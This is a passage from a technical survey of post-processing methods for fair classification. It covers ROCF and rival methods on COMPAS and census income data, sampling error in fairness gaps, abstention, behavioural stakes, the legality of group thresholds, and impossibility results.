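On ACSIncome, ROCF and the oracle have the same accuracy, 0.75 when groups are defined by sex and 0.69 when they are defined by race. ROCF therefore loses almost no accuracy by choosing its rule on one sample and applying it to another. The loss in accuracy comes from the fairness criteria and the quality of the scores.

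Most of that loss of accuracy comes from predictive parity, as in the example with groups A and B. On COMPAS, LinearPost nearly satisfied all three linear criteria and lost one percentage point of accuracy, but the PPV gap doubled. ROCF returned the gap to its original size but lost six more points of accuracy. In ProPublica's counts, 53 per cent of defendants were not arrested again, so rating nobody as higher risk would be about 53 per cent accurate. By this rough comparison, imposing the four criteria removed about half of the model's gain in accuracy over that baseline.

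The experiments set no limit on the FOR gap, and it grew in all of them, as the base-rate identity predicts. It rose from 0.03 to 0.15 on COMPAS and from 0.08 to 0.23 on ACSIncome by race.

COMPAS is also weak evidence because Jiang and Dobriban started from ProPublica's two-year file, with the errors that Barenstein found in it.

### What counts as meeting the limit

ROCF's PPV gap on COMPAS averaged 0.07, above the limit of 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Jiang and Dobriban still mark the limit as met because they accept any average within two standard deviations of it. By this rule, an average gap of 0.13 would also have passed.

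The rule favours methods whose results vary more. On COMPAS, Celis and colleagues' method had a selection-rate gap of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.17, so it would have passed even with an average gap of 0.39. The unconstrained classifier also passes on PPV, with the same gap as ROCF (0.07 ± 0.04). So on COMPAS, ROCF kept the PPV gap from growing while closing the other gaps, but did not reduce the PPV gap.

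Two standard deviations is a generous margin for judging an average over 50 runs, because the average varies much less than a single run. An organisation deploys one rule, so it would want to know how often a run stays within the limit. The COMPAS runs averaged 0.07, so a large share of them must have exceeded 0.05.

### Three criteria at a tolerance of 0.10

The second experiment added FOR parity. Jiang and Dobriban dropped demographic parity and predictive equality and doubled the tolerance to 0.10, because at 0.05 they often found no solution. This left limits on TPR, PPV and FOR.

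| Data and method | Accuracy | Gap in s | Gap in TPR | Gap in FPR | Gap in PPV | Gap in FOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, no constraint | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| COMPAS, ROCF | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| ACSIncome by race, no constraint | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| ACSIncome by race, ROCF | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

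With two groups, the loss of accuracy was small. On COMPAS, ROCF lowered accuracy by three points, and the two fairness gaps that had no limits set on them also shrank. On ACSIncome, with groups defined by sex, accuracy on the post-processing sample stayed at 0.79, and the rule needed no extra randomness.

With five racial groups, the three listed gaps ended close to 0.10, while the selection-rate gap doubled to 0.48 and the FPR gap rose from 0.09 to 0.57. An FPR gap of 0.57 means that in at least one group the rule gives a positive decision to more than half of the lower-income people. The accuracy of 0.57 is also about what a rule would achieve by predicting a low income for everyone. That rule would be right for between 53 and 64 per cent of people, going by the base rates in Bell and colleagues' census data.

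The identity explains why selection rates moved so far apart. When PPV and FOR are each held close across groups, selection rates have to differ to account for the difference in base rates. The smaller the gap between a rule's PPV and its FOR, the more the selection rates must differ. If the base rates of two groups differ by 0.20 and the tolerance accounts for 0.10 of that, a rule with a PPV only 0.2 above its FOR needs selection rates 0.5 apart.

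A loan or benefits office using this classifier would accept people from some groups at very different rates from others, but a developer who saw only the three listed gaps would consider it nearly fair. Reporting the gaps for every criterion, including those without limits, takes little extra work and would reveal the problem.

### How often the guard fired

The next table shows how often ROCF's feasibility guard had to loosen the tolerances, and by what factor α.

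| Criteria | COMPAS | ACSIncome by sex | ACSIncome by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, TPR, FPR, PPV at 0.05 | Never | Never | Never |
| TPR, PPV, FOR at 0.10 | 10% of runs, mean α 1.01 | Never | 66% of runs, mean α 1.04 |

Jiang and Dobriban conclude that the guard rarely fires and relaxes the criteria only slightly when it does. The zeros in the first row are weak evidence of how hard it is to meet the four criteria with a useful rule, since a rule can usually meet them by selecting almost nobody. The second row includes both PPV and FOR, so a rule can't meet the criteria by selecting almost nobody or almost everybody. The guard therefore fires when base rates differ too much for any rule based on the score to meet them.

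The oracle's search on the test data needed the guard about as often, in 64 per cent of runs by race and 8 per cent on COMPAS. So the difficulty comes from the data and the scores, not from an unlucky post-processing sample.

The mean α seems to include the runs in which the guard did not fire, since the mean is exactly 1.00 where the guard never fired. If so, α averaged about 1.06 over the runs by race in which the guard fired. Part of this small relaxation may come from the spacing of ROCF's grid, which here could produce an α of up to about 1.09 even when a solution existed at the requested tolerances.

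These experiments also did not test the guard on all five criteria at 0.05, the case that needed an α of about 2.73 in the example.

### The rivals and the running times

Jiang and Dobriban ran the competing methods themselves, and some of the poor results look more like set-up failures than limits of the methods. MFOpt, from Hsu and colleagues, left a selection-rate gap of 0.26, five times the limit, on the same COMPAS sample used to fit it, so the fitted rule did not solve the constrained problem. MFOpt's solver sometimes returned probabilities that did not add up to 1, and Jiang and Dobriban rescaled them, which can itself break the constraints.

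Celis and colleagues' method had an accuracy of 0.50 on COMPAS, lower than that of rating nobody as higher risk. Its selection-rate gap of 0.05 ± 0.17 suggests that most runs had almost no gap and a few had a very large one. On ACSIncome by sex, its accuracy was 0.79, but the gaps in selection rate and PPV were both 0.11, even on the sample used for fitting. The results by race include neither of these two methods.

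Jiang and Dobriban ran LinearPost with either a single criterion or equalized odds, although it can impose all three linear criteria together. It was certain to fail on predictive parity. The comparison with the oracle is more informative than the comparisons with competing methods, because it does not depend on how well those methods were configured.

ROCF is slower than the simpler methods. The longest runs, on ACSIncome by race, took about 60 minutes on one processor core. Run time rises sharply when the guard fires. An hour is acceptable for a rule computed once before deployment, but it would be a nuisance for a team comparing many models or sets of tolerances.

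### Why gaps reopen on new data

On COMPAS, ROCF's PPV gap was 0.07 on the test data, up from 0.05 on the post-processing sample, where it was at the limit. Selection-rate gaps were 0.05 on both. Sampling error is enough to explain the increase in the PPV gap.

PPV is measured only on the people selected, who may be a small part of the group. In the example, the four-criterion rule with round numbers selects 180 of the 1,000 people in A and 132 of the 1,000 in B, so the standard error of the PPV gap is about 0.053, which is larger than the tolerance. The selection-rate gap is measured on all 2,000 people, and its standard error is about 0.016.

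Suppose the PPV gap is exactly 0.05 on the sample used to choose the rule. On a fresh sample of the same size, the difference in PPV between groups will vary from this with a standard error of about 0.074, because both samples contain error. The gap is the absolute value of that difference, so errors that push the difference past zero do not cancel out. As a result, the measured gap averages about 0.07, with a standard deviation of 0.05. On COMPAS, where each sample has about 1,850 people, ROCF's result was 0.07 ± 0.04.

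More data helps only if the smallest group also grows. On ACSIncome, the post-processing and test samples each have more than 580,000 people. With two groups, every limit held on the test data to two decimal places. With five racial groups, the PPV gap was again 0.07, probably because it depends on a few hundred or a few thousand people in the smallest groups. Having more groups also widens the measured gap by chance. If all groups have the same size and true rate, the largest gap among five groups averages 2.3 standard errors of a single group's rate, compared with 1.1 for two groups.

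*Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) proves that, for models that predict a number, the violation of demographic parity on new data shrinks as the post-processing sample grows, however good or bad the original model is. The proof needs no true labels, so a developer can enlarge the sample without collecting more of them. It uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the error in the estimated share of a group scoring above any threshold. With 95 per cent confidence, that error is at most 0.043 in a group of 1,000 people and 0.21 in a group of 42.

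Predictive parity needs labels. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) describes a method that exactly equalises PPV and FOR when the scores are calibrated within each group. Calibration on a finite sample is only approximate, so some violation of predictive parity remains on real data, but the violations in the paper's experiments were small and often far below the worst-case bound.

Post-processing for equalized odds appears to work on new data when the dataset is large. Cruz and Hardt chose thresholds on 20 per cent of each census dataset and reported success on another 20 per cent. Their datasets had between 0.6 and 2.3 million rows, though, and few organisations have that much labelled data.

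### When a single constraint helps or harms

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* applied ThresholdOptimizer, a widely used tool from the Fairlearn package, to eight prediction problems in areas including lending, law school admissions, health care and education. Two of the eight use the same law school data. The paper tested up to three models per problem, for a total of 21 combinations of problem and model.

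A demographic-parity constraint reduced the selection-rate gap more often when the gap was large to begin with. It reduced the gap in 9 of 14 cases where the gap began above 0.2, but widened it in 3 of 4 cases where it began below 0.05. In agricultural lending, for instance, one model's gap grew from 0.009 to 0.031.

Four of the five failures among cases with large starting gaps came from tiny groups. The COMPAS test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. Because the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates, a single person could determine its size. One unconstrained model had an equalized-odds gap of 1.000 with these groups and 0.296 without them. When the study excluded groups with fewer than 30 test records, the constraint reduced the gap in 13 of 14 cases.

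The fifth failure came from choosing thresholds on the model's training data. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, can fit its training data almost perfectly, so its scores there are far more confident than its scores for new people. On the student data, thresholds chosen on the training set widened the random forest's gap from 0.235 to 0.363, while thresholds chosen on held-out data reduced it to 0.007. For the other two kinds of model, the held-out thresholds gave smaller improvements, perhaps because holding out data left less for training. Held-out data is still the safer choice, since nobody can tell in advance whether the model has overfitted.

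A model can have similar prediction rates across groups and still make bad decisions. One Lending Club model predicted default for borrowers in the lowest income quarter 2.8 times as often as for those in the highest. With the constraint, the ratio was 0.97, but the model predicted default for about 40 per cent of borrowers in every quarter, up from under 4 per cent. The true default rate was 20 per cent. Some of this change comes from the tool's objective, balanced accuracy, which weights defaulters and non-defaulters equally. The study had no unconstrained rule with the same objective, so the effect of the constraint cannot be separated from that of the objective.

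The study also simulated drift, a gradual change in the data after deployment, by moving each model's gap 60 per cent of the way back to its starting value. A monitor that adds up small excesses over a gap of 0.1 flagged nine of the 21 models almost immediately, because the constraint had never brought their gaps below 0.1. It flagged five others seven or eight steps into the drift. The size of the drift was assumed, so the simulation tests only the monitor.

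Post-processing has also had only partial success in medicine. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes a classifier for opioid misuse with unequal false negative rates. The research team tried race-specific thresholds and then recalibration for each racial group, but some inequality in referrals for treatment and education remained.

### A college that cannot change the model

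Colleges use early warning systems to predict which new students will not finish their courses, and advisers contact the students these systems flag. Colleges often buy the systems and can adjust only their outputs. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) simulated this situation with 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. They built a stand-in for the vendor's model, treated it as closed, and tested six post-processing methods on 42,138 students. In this study a positive decision is a prediction of success, so a false positive is a struggling student whom no adviser contacts.

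None of the six methods improved fairness consistently, and two widened a gap between groups. Before any correction, the model predicted success for 92 per cent of international students and 76 per cent of domestic students. Two of the implementations nevertheless treated international students as disadvantaged because they were the smaller group. The first changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and raised their false positive rate from 0.56 to 0.77. When McConvey and colleagues instead treated the group with the lowest rate of positive predictions as disadvantaged, the first method changed no predictions, and the second cut the gap in positive predictions from 16 to 9 percentage points. The mistake was in how the researchers adapted the methods, but an institution could easily make it too, because for age and gender the smallest group did have the lowest rate of positive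 predictions.

Another method equalised the groups by predicting success for about half of the students in each. It would have flagged about half of all students, but the college's advisers can handle only 8 to 25 per cent.

McConvey and colleagues also used the bias scores of Chen and colleagues, with a tolerance of 0.05. Strictly enforcing this limit for domestic and international students gave a rule that predicted failure for everybody. The limit conflicted with a second requirement, a minimum accuracy of 0.70, and the software then loosened the tolerance to 0.10. The failed search does not prove that no acceptable rule exists, because it covered only 100 values of a single threshold and inferred each student's group from the score alone, although the college knows which students are international.

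For gender, the same method met the limit on the TPR gap, but false positive rates rose from 0.56 to 0.84 for women and from 0.41 to 0.73 for men, so many more struggling students would have gone without help. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for cases like this, where the measured gap closes but the errors stay the same or get worse.

The likely cause is a very small group. Before the correction, the TPRs for women and men were 0.97 and 0.93, within 0.05 of each other, but the TPR for students of unknown gender was 0.67. The test data included only 42 of these students, and the published rates imply that 18 of them succeeded and the model identified 12 of those. One student more or less changes the group's TPR by 0.056, which is more than the tolerance, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.43 to 0.88. The method chose its threshold on a separate sample,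 but the group was about as small there. The method changed the predictions of 4,842 students to close this gap.

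## What can be done other than loosening the tolerances?

In the example, the five criteria become compatible only when every tolerance rises from 0.05 to about 0.136. A developer who cannot accept gaps of that size can drop a criterion, improve the score, refer some cases to a person, or change what the decision is worth to the people it affects. This section covers those options first, then the objections to post-processing that apply at any tolerance.

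### Dropping a criterion

Most of the conflict is between equal error rates and predictive parity. The table shows the most accurate rule in the example when a developer insists on one exactly and drops everything else:

| Criterion kept | Accuracy | Gap in s | Gap in TPR | Gap in FPR | Gap in PPV | Gap in FOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | 0.740 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
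| Predictive parity | 0.750 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.03 |

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, explain that people put error rates first because they think two people who act alike should have the same chance of a yes, whatever their group. Under exact predictive parity, 38 per cent of A's negatives get a yes, compared with 10 per cent of B's. If a yes meant "high risk", harmless members of A would be nearly four times as likely as harmless members of B to receive that label.

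Penn and Patty's model also shows how a classifier affects people's incentives to repay a loan or obey a rule. Doing so raises a person's chance of a positive decision from the FPR to the TPR, and equalized odds makes this increase the same for everybody. In the example, the best rule with equal PPVs and equal TPRs gives an increase of 0.27 in A and 0.40 in B, so people in A have less incentive to repay or obey.

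People who put predictive parity first focus on whoever relies on the decision, and want a yes to be equally reliable for every group. Otherwise, a judge or lender who knows a person's group has a reason to trust a yes less for the group with the lower PPV, and that group loses some of the benefit of being selected. Mistaken selections can also hurt the people selected. Under the rule that keeps the three linear criteria within 0.05, 88 of the 250 people selected in B have a negative label, compared with 50 of the 300 in A. If the decision is a loan, borrowers from B default about twice as often, and more of them end up with damaged credit records.

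Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, think the choice of criterion depends on the setting, with equal error rates perhaps coming first for courts and equal selection rates for employers. But the setting alone does not settle the choice, since Northpointe defended predictive parity for a criminal-justice tool. It helps more to ask who is harmed by a mistake. In the example, predictive parity is the less harmful choice for the organisation, and most of the harm it does falls on the people wrongly classified.

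### Improving the score for the group it serves worst

Better data about the harder-to-predict group would enlarge its ROC hull and raise the limit on how informative an exact equalized-odds rule can be for both groups. Such a rule has to use an operating point that lies in every group's ROC hull, so the group with the least informative score limits everyone. Matsui Smola and Smola measured this on census income data, COMPAS and Californian income data, with ten random splits of each. In all 30 cases, the most informative rule with equal error rates had the same TPR − FPR as the best threshold rule for the harder-to-predict group. Equalizing error rates therefore lowered TPR − FPR only for the other group.

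In the running example, the hulls are identical, so a better score for B alone would not improve exact equalized odds. It would help with predictive parity, because B's PPV currently cannot exceed 0.682. Suppose new data moved half of the negatives at B's top level down to the middle level. The top level would then contain 50 per cent of B's positives and 5 per cent of its negatives, which would raise its PPV to 0.811. The best rule that keeps demographic parity, equal opportunity, predictive equality and predictive parity within 0.05 would then have an accuracy of 0.704 instead of 0.675.

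A better score would change which operating points a rule can reach, but the conflict over all five criteria would remain. A better score does not change how many people in each group have a positive label, and with these base rates not even a perfect classifier can meet them all at 0.05.

Changing the model's inputs runs into the same limit. Fair representation learning builds features meant to hide the group but still predict the label. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, features carry no predictive signal if they have the same distribution in both groups, overall and among people with the same label. If the features only approximately meet these conditions, a slightly looser form of the earlier limit on TPR − FPR for relaxed linear criteria applies to any yes-or-no decision based on them. Matsui Smola and Smola also trained three kinds of feature encoder, and most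 of the results fell well below the limit.

### Referring some cases to a person

A classifier can abstain on some cases and leave them to a human decision-maker. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) presents this as a way to have a rule that is both accurate and fair, with the drawback that the rule doesn't decide every case. The organisation sets the abstention rate to suit the number of experts it has.

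It matters which cases the classifier abstains on. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of methods that abstain on uncertain cases, found that they lower the error rate without balancing predictions between groups. Methods that did not abstain had the best result on five of the six fairness measures reported.

Yin, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Classifiers That Abstain Without Harm*, choose the cases with fairness in mind. An integer program goes through a labelled sample and decides for each person whether to keep the classifier's decision, reverse it or abstain. It minimises errors under three limits:

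- the gap between groups stays within a tolerance,
- the share of each group referred stays below a cap,
- each group's error rate, among the cases still decided automatically, is no higher than before ("no harm").

The program needs true labels, which nobody has for new cases, so two neural networks learn to imitate its choices.

For demographic parity, Yin and colleagues prove exactly when the program has a solution. If A is the group with the higher base rate and e is a group's original error rate, the cap on referrals from A must be at least

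1 − [1 + δ + e_B − (π_A − π_B)] / (1 − e_A).

With a base-rate gap of 0.3, error rates of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.05, 5.6 per cent of group A must be referred. At a tolerance of 0.10, no referrals are necessary. The group with the lower base rate never needs any.

These figures are too optimistic for a real classifier. Yin and colleagues prove that equal opportunity and equalized odds are always feasible without referrals. As their appendix explains, this is because the program uses the true labels, so it can reverse every wrong decision and produce a perfect classifier. They call that solution trivial and propose a further constraint to exclude it. The formula for demographic parity has the same weakness. In the running example it gives a negative number, which would mean that no referrals are needed. But without referrals, the only score-based rule that satisfies "no harm" is the original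 classifier, which has a selection-rate gap of 0.33.

In the example, the classifier can abstain on everyone at A's middle score level and on 30 people at the top level, 280 people in total. The remaining automatic decisions select 27 per cent of A and 22 per cent of B, and A's error rate falls from 25 to about 20 per cent. If the classifier may also reverse decisions, 180 abstentions are enough, even with B's decisions unchanged.

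Yin and colleagues count a referred person as not selected, so the tolerance covers only the automatic decisions. Of the 280 people referred, 175 have a positive label. A reviewer who judged all of them correctly would raise A's selection rate to 0.445 and the gap to 0.225. A reviewer who accepted everyone would bring back the original gap of 0.33. Referral can improve accuracy, because a reviewer may know things that the score doesn't include, but the reviewer then faces the conflict over selection rates.

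In experiments on income, COMPAS and law school data, the method generally reduced gaps more than two earlier abstaining classifiers did at similar abstention rates, but it lost a little accuracy in some settings. The networks matched the program's choices on 76 to 98 per cent of training cases, depending on the dataset and criterion. Yin and colleagues left testing human decisions on the referred cases to future work.

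### Changing the stakes of a decision

All the impossibility results assume that base rates are fixed. Penn and Patty drop this assumption. In their model, the label is something a person chooses, such as complying with a tax rule, and the choice depends on what the classifier will do.

Each person has a private cost c of complying, which can be negative for people who would comply anyway. After the choice, the person produces a noisy score, and the classifier gives a yes or a no. A yes is worth r, which Penn and Patty call the stakes. Complying raises the chance of a yes from FPR to TPR, so a person complies when

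c ≤ r·(TPR − FPR).

The base rate is the share of the group whose cost is below this cut-off. An institution can therefore change the base rates if it can set r separately for each group. Penn and Patty first give both groups the same TPR and FPR, using randomised post-processing like that of Hardt and colleagues, then adjust the stakes until both groups comply at the same rate. Both groups then have identical outcome tables, which satisfies all five criteria exactly. They prove that this is always possible without discouraging compliance in either group.

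The drawback is that the same decision has different consequences for different groups. Suppose that in the running example both groups are at (0.1, 0.5), costs in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a yes is worth 1 to everybody. Base rates of 0.5 in A and 0.3 in B then imply average costs of 0.40 and 0.92. Raising B's base rate to 0.5 would require making a yes worth 2.3 to members of B, so a lender would have to offer them much better terms than it offers members of A.

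Equal stakes sometimes work too, depending on how costs are distributed:

| Costs in the two groups (mean, standard deviation) | Stakes needed | Share complying in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) and (1, 1) | Higher for the second group | 50% in Penn and Patty's solution |
| (0, 2) and (1, 1) | Equal and positive | 84% |
| (0, 2) and (−1, 1) | Equal and negative | 16% |

In the first row, one group faces higher costs throughout, and no stake that is the same for both groups can equalise their base rates. In the third row, equal stakes can equalise them only if a yes from the classifier is a penalty, which discourages compliance in both groups.

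The model assumes that people know the classifier's error rates and respond to them, that they value a positive decision whether or not they deserve it, and that the score's relation to behaviour stays the same. Setting the stakes also requires knowing the distribution of costs, which institutions rarely know. Penn and Patty say that the model suits tax compliance, regulation and benefit eligibility but not past crimes or medical diagnoses, where the label is already fixed, so it does not resolve the COMPAS dispute. Their result is a proof of what is possible, and they did not test it on data.

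### Are group-specific thresholds lawful?

In the United States, treating people differently because of race or sex is disparate treatment, and a neutral rule that harms one group more has a disparate impact. Setting a different threshold for each group reduces disparate impact through disparate treatment. Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans cut-off scores that differ by group in employment tests. Singh and colleagues regard group thresholds as illegal in lending as well, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but this is a computer-science paper's interpretation of the law, not a court ruling.

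Federal agencies eased the legal pressure on lenders in 2026. On 22 April the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending, issued a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* adds that lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special-purpose credit programmes. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) gives 21 July as the effective date. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued over the rule on 27 May, arguing that the bureau had exceeded its authority.

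Employment policy has moved the same way. As well as the Uniform Guidelines, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has rescinded its guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans, which it now considers inconsistent with Title VII, according to Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*. Employers still face disparate-impact claims under Title VII. A US lender now has less legal reason to close a gap, and closing it with group thresholds is still risky.

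European Union law separates direct discrimination, which is treating someone worse because of a protected trait, from indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. A higher threshold for one sex or ethnic group looks like direct discrimination, which the equality directives permit only under narrow exceptions such as positive action. The Court of Justice rejected an automatic preference for equally qualified women in *Kalanke* (1995), but accepted a preference in *Marschall* (1997) because the employer still considered each candidate individually. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a preference for less qualified candidates. A threshold that software applies automatically is closer to the rejected schemes, but these cases concerned public-sector jobs, so it is uncertain how they apply to a credit model. The EU's AI Act lets providers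 of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards, but the equality directives still apply.

One option is an attribute-blind rule. This lowers accuracy, and it may be legally risky if the rule estimates each person's race and shifts the threshold accordingly. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the bureau now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination in its supervision, and code that computes the probability of someone's race could be such evidence. A more cautious option is to use group data only to compare models. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) describes the "less discriminatory alternative" principle, under which an organisation should choose the model with the least disparate impact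 among equally effective ones. The organisation then applies one threshold to everybody, but the gaps between groups may still exceed the tolerances.

### Do coin flips treat like people differently?

Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar decisions. It usually limits the difference between two people's decisions to a constant times the distance between them, measured on relevant characteristics. Coin flips seem to violate this directly. In the example that adds predictive parity to the linear criteria, the rule picks purely at random which of the 300 people at A's top level get a yes.

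A defender of the lottery can reply that all 300 people had the same chance, so the rule treats them identically if the requirement applies to probabilities instead of outcomes. A fixed threshold also separates people who are nearly alike every time, whereas a lottery gives each of them a chance.

This reply does not cover differences between groups or between score levels. Benítez-Peña and colleagues point out that group thresholds treat similar people inconsistently even without randomising. Under the three-criterion rule, a person at the middle level has a 13 per cent chance of being accepted in group B and none in group A. The four-criterion rule also randomly accepts some people from A's bottom level while refusing many at the top level, who are far more likely to be positive.

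Benítez-Peña and colleagues answer that individual fairness is not sufficient either. It depends on a measure of similarity, and if past discrimination shaped the characteristics in that measure, consistent treatment passes the discrimination on. This is a reason to accept some group thresholds, but it doesn't justify coin flips that put lower-scoring people ahead of higher-scoring ones. A developer can limit the flips to ties at the threshold and drop predictive parity if that makes the tolerances unreachable. Fixing each person's random number in advance also helps, because it prevents people from reapplying until they get a favorable result.

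### Making one group worse off

The three-criterion rule reaches parity mainly by lowering A's TPR from 0.8 to 0.5, and B gains very little. If we want equality in order to help the disadvantaged group, this rule does little to achieve that.

The criteria do not require this result. Another rule puts A at (0.277, 0.765) and B at (0.327, 0.808) and also keeps the gaps in selection rate, TPR and FPR within 0.05:

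| Rule | Accuracy | Positives selected in A | Positives selected in B | Total selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.765 | 400 | 150 | 770 |
| Most accurate within 0.05 | 0.737 | 250 | 162 | 550 |
| Raising B instead | 0.729 | 383 | 242 | 992 |

Raising B adds only about 16 errors among the 2,000 people, but it requires 442 more positive decisions, 229 of them for people with a negative label. A lender who loses money on each default, or a college with a fixed number of places, may be unable to make that many. Where a positive decision harms the person who receives it, as in COMPAS, raising B would mean flagging more people in that group.

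A developer who wants to prevent levelling down can add a minimum TPR for each group to the linear program, since the minimum is a linear constraint. Setting A's minimum at 0.75, for example, excludes the most accurate rule and allows the one that raises B's TPR. Yin and colleagues' "no harm" limit does something similar for accuracy. Either limit can make the problem infeasible when places are scarce, but the developer learns from this that parity is possible only at one group's expense.

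### Can a longer checklist certify fairness?

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if the two groups' data differ at all, a classifier that passes every criterion its developer listed still fails some other criterion. They call this the Pokémon theorem.

Each criterion in the theorem compares an average between groups. Demographic parity, for instance, compares the average of a quantity that is 1 for people selected and 0 for the rest. The proof represents the difference between the groups' data as an arrow in a space with a very large, usually infinite, number of dimensions, and each criterion as a direction in that space. A classifier satisfies a criterion when the arrow is at right angles to that criterion's direction. Even if the classifier satisfies every criterion on the list, the arrow still has some length because the groups differ, so the criterion that points along the arrow fails.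 Adding that criterion to the list does not solve the problem, because for any finite list there are pairs of groups that satisfy everything on it and still differ.

Unlike the earlier impossibility results, the theorem holds even when base rates are equal. It also covers tolerances. Once the m criteria are on a common scale and their directions are perpendicular, if the vector is longer than √m times the tolerance, at least one criterion outside the list still fails.

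Despite its broad name, the theorem covers only two groups and a yes-or-no label, and it defines "fair" as the groups' data having identical distributions. Almost any difference therefore counts as a violation, even one that nobody would object to, such as a different average commuting distance. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether a difference matters depends on the decision. They also show that a finite list is enough when the class of criteria is limited or the data take only finitely many values. The score in the example has three levels, so two groups' scores have the same distribution if the groups have the same shares of people at the top and middle levels.

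Adding criteria helps in practice if the developer chooses the best possible ones. The largest remaining difference then shrinks as the list grows, and on COMPAS it became too small to measure after two. However, those criteria are the directions in which people's data vary most, and they may not match demographic parity, equalized odds or any other test that a regulator or defendant would recognise.
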